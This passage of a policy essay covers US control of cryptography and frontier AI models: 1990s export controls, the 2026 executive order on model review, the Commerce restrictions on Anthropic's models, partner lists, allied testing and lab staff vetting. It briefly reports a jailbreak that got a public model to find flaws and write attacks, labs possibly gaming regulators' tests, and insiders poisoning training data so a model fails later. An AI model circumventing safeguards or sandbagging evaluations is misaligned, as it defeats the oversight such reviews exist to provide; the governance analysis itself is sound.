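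In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release them to investigators with legal authority. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret, so buyers could not check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. The chip attached a block of data to each call to identify the key. A 16-bit checksum protected this block, so a computer could forge an acceptable one by trying about 65,000 combinations. Few people bought the chip, and the project ended within a few years.

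In 1996 a National Research Council committee undermined the policy's main assumption by judging widespread private use of cryptography "inevitable in the long run" and on balance beneficial. This account comes from *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group that opposed the controls.

Court rulings also put pressure on the US government's encryption controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one, finding that the rules gave officials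 almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and allowed no proper review by a court.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, so Bernstein's victory is not binding. Before the rehearing, the administration rewrote the rules. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption to most countries after a single review. In a similar case that year, Junger v. Daley, the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected speech, but left the government more room to regulate what the code does when someone runs it.

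Export controls on encryption had an effect, since many people abroad used weak encryption for most of the 1990s. They also left vulnerabilities behind. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules requiring export-strength encryption had gone, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to fall back on it.

### How long did secret discoveries stay secret?

Cryptography has two well-documented cases in which an agency or its partner made a discovery, hid it, and saw outsiders find it again.

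| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | James Ellis, GCHQ, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | Under 4 years |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Under 3 years |
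| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The first three rows are part of the same history. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, worked out the foundations of public-key cryptography years before anyone in a university. It did not reveal this until December 1997, a few weeks after the death of James Ellis, one of the GCHQ cryptographers responsible. For the last two decades of that secrecy, the ideas were already in textbooks, so GCHQ was protecting only its own history.

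IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers that scramble data in blocks, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The attacker feeds in pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them and studies how that difference changes through the cipher. Patterns that turn up more often than expected by chance reveal information about the key. IBM strengthened DES against the attack. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained in 1994 that IBM had consulted the NSA and decided to keep its design reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful attack and reduced the United States' lead over other countries.

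Because of that silence, outsiders could see that parts of DES had been chosen with great care but not why, and many suspected the NSA of planting a weakness. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the agency's role and concluded in its *Unclassified Summary* that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped with the cipher's internal tables, but had not tampered with the design. Other designers, unaware of the attack, produced ciphers that were vulnerable to it. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, was one of the first to be broken.

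Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer because few outsiders were looking for it. Several people in American universities were working on public-key ideas by the mid-1970s, while serious public study of block ciphers was only beginning. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the government had examined every idea in public cryptography so far, usually some years earlier, which suggests that the pattern extended beyond these two cases. He expected academics and companies to catch up in the next decade.

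The table shows only when the public caught up. A foreign agency may have caught up earlier and kept it secret. The table also leaves out any discovery that is still secret, so the typical gap could be longer.

### What could make clearances compulsory?

In 1980, Justice Department lawyer H. Miles Foy set out the government's options for stopping a disclosure, in an order that is still useful. Officials can stop a disclosure if the person has agreed to secrecy or has a special relationship with the government. They can also act under a carefully written criminal law if the danger is serious enough. Without either basis, a court might still grant an injunction in a rare case of grave danger. If the person has no secrecy agreement or special relationship with the government, the government "may have no remedy at all".

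Contracts are the easiest way for governments to restrict private research. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book he had published without the review he had promised to accept. An agency could similarly require a company's cryptography team to hold clearances as a condition of a contract. But researchers can decline, as Leonard Adleman said he would when the NSA offered to fund part of his work in 1980. He worried about what would happen if the agency wanted to classify the results and he refused. The Supreme Court has also limited how far the government can use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded project.

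The government can impose export controls without the consent of those they restrict. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department wide powers, which it used in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models. The control list already includes products designed to defeat encryption and the technology for developing them. Under the deemed-export rules, the department could make vetting a condition of a foreign employee's licence, but it could not use those rules to keep out an American. The rules also generally exempt published work, so a company could escape them by publishing its attack on encryption, which is the outcome the NSA most wants to avoid.

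The Invention Secrecy Act gives the government almost no means of keeping a new method for breaking a cipher secret. The government can order secrecy only after a laboratory files a patent application, and a laboratory has little reason to patent such a method.

Emergency powers are narrower than they look. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. That might cover a foreign investor or customer, but it is an awkward basis for licensing American mathematicians at an American company. Congress has also exempted most informational materials from the Act. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from industry, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to require reports on the training of very large AI models. That law would support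 the NSA's proposed first look at new findings better than it would support a clearance rule.

Only a new statute could clearly cover every private researcher, American or foreign. Congress could copy the Atomic Energy Act and make certain cryptographic findings secret as soon as they exist. In 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations looked for any existing basis for treating private cryptography this way and found none.

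The hard part would be defining which research to restrict. Bomb design is a fairly distinct subject, but research on breaking ciphers overlaps with number theory, algorithms and ordinary security testing. Davida told Congress that in computer science there is often little difference between theory and application. Rivest made a similar complaint about Adleman's grant, which he regarded as basic research into what makes a computation hard or easy. A statute covering all attacks on encryption would include much of the research in a university's mathematics department, while a list of particular ciphers would show foreign agencies where to look.

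### The free-speech objection

American courts treat a ban on speech before it happens, called prior restraint, as the most suspect kind of censorship. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a history of the Vietnam War that the government itself had produced and classified. A private researcher's own discovery has a stronger claim to protection than a government document. The Justice Department reached that conclusion in May 1978, when its lawyers advised the White House that arms-export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The opinion became public only when a House subcommittee released it in February 1980.

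The best reply is that a clearance rule would regulate access to a dangerous tool, not publication. The companies own the unreleased models, already decide which employees may use them, and can forbid those employees to discuss the results. A rule about who runs code-breaking experiments on such models would not silence anyone who is now free to speak. Similarly, Congress requires anyone who works with certain dangerous germs and toxins, even in a private laboratory, to pass an FBI check first. Courts also defer to the government on security. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful ways of settling disputes.

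This reply is fairly strong for a small team with an unreleased model, and weaker for anyone else. An inspector can lock away a germ, but a mathematician with a notebook and a public model is mostly thinking and writing, and requiring a licence for that is very close to requiring a licence to speak. Warren's argument about time would support a short restriction on a confirmed attack while operators replaced the cipher, but would not easily support a permanent clearance requirement for everyone doing "sensitive cryptography".

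Inman himself proposed limits in 1979 that would answer some of these worries. He suggested restricting only a small core of critical information, requiring the government to prove its case before a judge, perhaps in a special court with security precautions, and promptly compensating anyone who lost money as a result. The Ninth Circuit panel later faulted the export rules for lacking safeguards of this kind.

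Security clearances are a poor fit for private research. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outside bodies should not normally second-guess a refusal. That makes sense when the government is deciding whom to trust with its own secrets. But if a researcher needed a clearance to work on a private company's discoveries, a refusal would bar them from that research, and a judge would have little chance to review whether officials had good reason.

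## Who may use the most capable models, and who decides?

A government can control who uses a company's AI models without restricting the researchers who build them. In early 2026, American AI companies chose the first users of their strongest models themselves. From June onwards, the Trump administration ordered one company to cut off all foreigners and asked another to begin with a small group of customers. According to anonymous sources, it also started approving the lists of early users. None of these decisions depended on security clearances.

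### Anthropic chooses its own users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use the model for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named eleven launch partners, all based in the United States. They included Microsoft, Google, Apple, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 50 organisations had access at the start.

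The aim was to let maintainers of widely used software find its flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. Anthropic had worked with the US government for several weeks before the expansion, but it still made the final choice of partners. OpenAI ran a similar scheme for its cybersecurity model, called Daybreak.

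In early May the Commerce Department had already announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the laboratories saw cooperation partly as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

### What Executive Order 14409 allows

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up a review process.

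The process begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials must also set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Only cyber ability counts, so dangerous biological capabilities would not push a model over the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but because the benchmark is classified, a company with no cleared staff learns only what the government decides to tell it.

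The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director (who runs the White House's cyber office), the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but does not need their agreement.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on how long the release can stay restricted to these partners, so the public could wait far longer than a month. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against insider threats.

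The developer and the government then work together to choose the trusted partners, the organisations that may use the model before its general release. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help, including access to covered models where appropriate. It does not explain how an organisation can apply, whether a foreign one is eligible, or who makes the final decision if the developer and the government disagree.

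Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments, so a department could still require licences under a different law. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

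Early commentators disagreed about which part of section 3 would matter more. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that secret benchmarks and government decisions could turn a voluntary review into gatekeeping that favours established companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treated the benchmark as useful groundwork for the mandatory system that section 3(c) rules out.

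### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with cybersecurity safeguards. The government had helped test it and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the restricted model. The rule applied worldwide, including inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for every customer. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts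 of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported later in June that parts of the National Security Agency had also lost access to Mythos 5.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had alerted senior officials. Researchers had apparently found a way to make the public model look for unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government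 to lift the restrictions.

Outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the danger. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Bloomberg obtained a copy and found that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. He identified a risk but gave no evidence that these two models posed it.

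Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, so the department did not have to write a rule for the whole industry. He relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, under the department's own regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user.

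Neither power fits a chatbot on a remote server very well. Customers of Mythos or Fable send text and get text back, but they never receive the model weights. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that authority. Mayer Brown's lawyers also found no precedent for a worldwide ban based on rules about specific countries. The letter applied equally to officials in London and Beijing.

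Objections came quickly. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that he seemed to be using export controls in a significant new way, with consequences for the rest of the industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.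 The department dropped the licence requirement while the lawsuit was still pending, so no court had ruled on its reading of the law.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

While Anthropic's models were under restriction, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. It showed the government its plans and the model's abilities, and the government asked it to begin with a limited release. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a few "trusted partners" and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company described the limited preview as a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider release within weeks.

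On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, which became generally available the next day after a delay of about two weeks. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) collects these statements and treats them as the start of routine government approval.

It is less clear how much the government controlled OpenAI's list of partners. Quartz (2026) reported that the government had vetted the partners, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names, which would not necessarily give the government a veto.

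Stronger evidence of control came in mid-July, when the administration launched Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had called for to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest models. One of them expected companies to need explicit government approval for each partner, with Gold Eagle putting the White House in charge. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the resulting report, also quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

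The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the choice of early users is part of a release's scope. The executive order supports a position between them, since it provides for the company and the government to choose the partners together. But a company that wants its model on the market soon has little reason to dispute a few of the government's choices, so choosing together may differ little from the government choosing alone.

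### The framework nobody outside can read

The June order required a voluntary framework by the start of August. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to go over it. The White House then decided not to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

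Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. According to reports and people familiar with the process, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition had a clear definition. Companies may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the finished product as possible. Several officials from across the administration conduct the review, with no single agency in charge.

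During those 30 days the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, this is the first known American arrangement to restrict how a laboratory uses its unreleased models internally. Such a restriction matters for the NSA's worries about cryptography because the laboratories made their discoveries with unreleased models. A review that starts when a model is nearly finished would probably come too late to catch such a discovery.

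The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would exempt the Chinese models that most worry American officials, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although a voluntary American framework could hardly bind these companies anyway. American developers of open models are unsure whether the exemption helps them, because they avoid the review but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has checked.

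There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories could try to game whatever tests regulators use. A company can't easily train a model to underperform on questions it has never seen. A published list of dangerous cyber tasks might also help attackers. But these arguments don't justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the appeal procedure (if there is one) or the rules for choosing partners.

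By the end of August the NSA had a leading role in the testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but would not name the companies taking part. Presumably the NSA does not have that access yet.

In public the administration continued to emphasise cooperation. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and with Elon Musk for xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).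 The accord deals with how companies supervise themselves, and according to its text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. The steps Rugaber and colleagues describe do not limit who may use a model.

### Models that never came out

The most serious claim about government control, and the hardest to check, is VandeHei's December report that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

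The report did not name the models or their developers, or describe how the government stopped them. "Pulled back" could refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already publicly known cases. "Rejected" suggests a case that was not public, since the government delayed GPT-5.6 but then let it go ahead. A rejection might also have been quite mild. For example, if testers found a weak safeguard and the company fixed it before launch, that could be described as either a rejection or a bug report.

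VandeHei found no clear explanation for why officials keep this work quiet. They may want to hide what their tests can detect, protect companies' product plans, or avoid defending in public a degree of control that the president's order disclaims. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead his "Super Intelligence Task Force". Clayton oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced that choice.

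### Is this licensing in all but name?

Under an ordinary licensing system, the law forbids an activity until an official permits it. Applicants can usually read the standard they must meet, and they can challenge a refusal. Anthropic faced a legal requirement of this kind for 18 days in June, but only for foreign users. Since then, no published rule has required a licence to release an AI model. The dispute is about whether companies are free to ignore the government's requests.

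The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that they are not. Its vice-president for technology policy, Adam Conner, regards the export order as an implicit threat behind every later request. OpenAI agreed to its limited launch two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and Conner is certain that OpenAI noticed. The timing is consistent with his view, although OpenAI gave a different reason for agreeing.

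Writers with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued that the order had created an involuntary approval system, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. It appeared on the day of OpenAI's preview. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had used similar words about Lutnick's letter within a week of its release.

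The administration answers that companies take part voluntarily and decide when to release their models. Section 3(c) and the NSA's apparent lack of access to some models support this. None of these reports describes a company that suffered for staying out of the testing programme. Supporters add that somebody has to check models that can find thousands of serious software flaws, and that the companies have asked for government involvement. Anthropic has called for stronger safeguards as models improve. Dan Shipper, who runs a company that sells subscriptions to AI tools, told Axios that the government's role was "super important" as long as it balanced safety with broad access.

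The critics have the stronger argument about the largest laboratories. A company about to launch a leading model has seen what happened to Anthropic, so it now has good reason to show the model to the government first and wait for a favourable answer. A small developer, or one that publishes its weights, can still release a model without asking anyone.

"Licensing" may even be too generous a term, because licence-holders normally have some protection. Anthropic reportedly had approval for Fable 5 and lost its foreign customers three days after launch, without a hearing or a published explanation. The administration had already put the company on a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the administration issued the June order because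 of a dangerous jailbreak, because of that dispute, or both. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the government accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while rejecting the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable, and a bank or software company left off the list has no published criteria it can use to challenge the decision.

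Trump's allies in the technology industry disagree about whether the limits are wise. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the United States departs from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, Sacks called it "how you lose the AI race". Others care more about predictability. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build a business around "a moving target".

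The critics also propose different remedies. Sacks wants fewer limits. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only under a statute that requires disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to take over the job from the national security apparatus.

### What allies can use

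American decisions about access affect other governments more than most American regulation does, because so few countries have frontier laboratories. When the G7 leaders met in France in June, while Anthropic's models were switched off around the world, some of the talk was about "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the leaders also knew they needed the leading models. Lutnick, who had signed the order, held meetings alongside the summit on how to widen access again.

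Britain was better placed than most countries because its AI Security Institute had been testing leading companies' models before release since 2023, by voluntary agreement. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September, and Reuters relayed it in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

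The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and added that the government had followed the same policy for every new frontier model.

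No law compelled the companies to obey the request, but Anthropic seems to have complied. It had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, a newer version, and said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" while it worked with the government to include more partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British testers.

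The American official's argument has some force. If a model can find flaws in American networks, the government would like to repair them before anyone else has the model, including a friendly country whose security might fail. Britain did get to examine Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in July, after the export order on Mythos had ended, so the policy was apparently about who went first. But going second is a real loss for a testing body, because a tester who finds a serious problem before release can ask the company to fix it before the public is exposed.

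The administration changed its mind within about three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British institute early access without displeasing the White House. In a summary published by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters interpreted the change as a softer line on international safety work. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The reversal removed an obstacle but gave Britain no right to see the models, so the institute still depends on the companies' consent and on Washington not objecting.

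It is less clear what access other allies will have. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), it was still an open question in mid-October whether the unpublished August framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The executive order neither includes nor excludes foreign trusted partners. The best guide so far is precedent, since the June exemption for Mythos 5 went to American organisations and Mythos 5.1 also started with them, with foreign ones to follow later. An allied hospital network or power company can therefore expect to wait, even if it runs the same vulnerable software as its American counterpart.

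Allies can sometimes learn about a danger without being able to use the model that found it, as happened when the NSA briefed Britain's cyber agency on the cryptographic weaknesses. Such a briefing lets an ally's experts judge a particular finding, but they cannot use it to search their own systems for other flaws.

The events of June showed countries outside this circle how dependent they were on Washington. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in an Indian newsletter on technology and geopolitics, Reddy (2026) pointed out that Washington had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks of the executive order. A foreign company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight and had no way to appeal to its own government.

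### China's draft export controls

China is considering formal controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that a Chinese company would face controls if it deployed a restricted model overseas, but not if foreigners used the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

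Lutnick's letter, by contrast, treated a foreigner's remote use of an American model as an export. Under the Chinese draft, a customer in Jakarta could keep using a restricted model running on servers in China, but the developer might need a licence to install it in an Indonesian data centre. The draft therefore seems intended to keep the technology in China, whereas the American order was meant to stop foreigners from using the models' capabilities.

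The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. China's leading developers publish many of their models' weights, so the exemption covers much of the Chinese AI that foreigners use today. Companies' freedom to publish future weights would depend on how officials apply the simpler procedure. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

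Beijing has at least published its proposal, so companies can see which technologies it covers and prepare. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

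## How are laboratory staff vetted, and can foreign researchers stay?

AI companies vet their own staff and publish little about how they do it. Government clearances cover only employees who handle classified information, so in most cases the company decides who can use an unreleased model or learn of a dangerous finding. Foreign researchers can still work at American laboratories, but export law can bar them from parts of their jobs.

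### What an insider could take or damage

Model weights are probably the most valuable thing to steal. A thief who copies them gets a finished model without paying to train it, and can run it without the developer's supervision. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company. Because weights are very large files, a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and limit how quickly data leaves. However, in *Security*, an undated talk about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

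Training methods are harder to guard because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Researchers interviewed by Harris and Harris (2025) for *America's Superintelligence Project* believed that a single insight could sometimes make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Limits on file transfers cannot prevent such a conversation, just as they cannot stop a cryptographer from describing a new way to break a cipher.

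An employee can also do damage without taking anything. Someone with access to an unreleased model might switch off its safeguards, tamper with its training data so that the finished model fails at a critical moment, or use it to look for software flaws to sell.

Laboratories describe their defences mostly in general terms. Several have promised in published security frameworks to strengthen protection as their models improve, according to Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. These promises are not legally binding, and they are hard to compare because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft rely on different technical standards. Some laboratories had reportedly begun vetting staff to prevent theft of intellectual property, but Mitch and colleagues found few details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether two laboratories that both claim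 to screen employees do so in similar ways.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report set out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to research insights and add measures for protecting them. The levels are cumulative, so a laboratory at level 4 would also do everything required at levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main staff measures added for research insights |
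|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | None specific to staff |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Surveillance for insider risk, reporting of relationships, strict travel rules, review of publications, job rotation |
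| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Clearances or equivalent checks, no remote work, travel restrictions, possibly housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and level 3 resembles what a careful defence contractor already does. Level 4 is a much bigger step. Employees would have to report certain relationships, work remotely only from approved places, and pass a check when they leave secure rooms. They would also have to take holidays, because irregularities often surface when the person hiding them is away.

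A determined intelligence service might still get someone through the hiring process, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely heavily on compartments, which divide sensitive knowledge so that no employee can reach all of it. From level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and at level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive. This would limit what a planted employee could steal, but it would also hinder research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

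The measures come from expert judgement and have not been tested against real spies. Twenty specialists took part in the study's workshop in May 2025, and the team interviewed eight experts in depth. Workshop participants rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for attackers of different abilities, and placed human intelligence-gathering and careless talk among the most serious threats. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research, although AI researchers would have to work under the restrictions. Participants disagreed about whether the strictest measures would be worth the lost productivity. Former intelligence staff mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money.

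### A private version of the clearance form

The most detailed proposal for vetting laboratory staff comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 to make security level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

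The standard would give every job one of five sensitivity levels, according to how close its holder gets to the protected models. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire but checked only against sources a company can lawfully use. People in the two highest levels would also be interviewed, as would their referees. Obligations increase with access:

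- At levels 1 and 2, employees sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and accept monitoring.
- At level 3, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- At level 4, they must also give notice of travel.
- At level 5, which covers custodians of the model weights, some restrictions continue after they leave the company.

A company would rescreen staff in its least sensitive roles every 18 months and those in its most sensitive roles every 13 months. Only level 5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present there at all times. Two people would also have to approve important operations on the weights, so a spy would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

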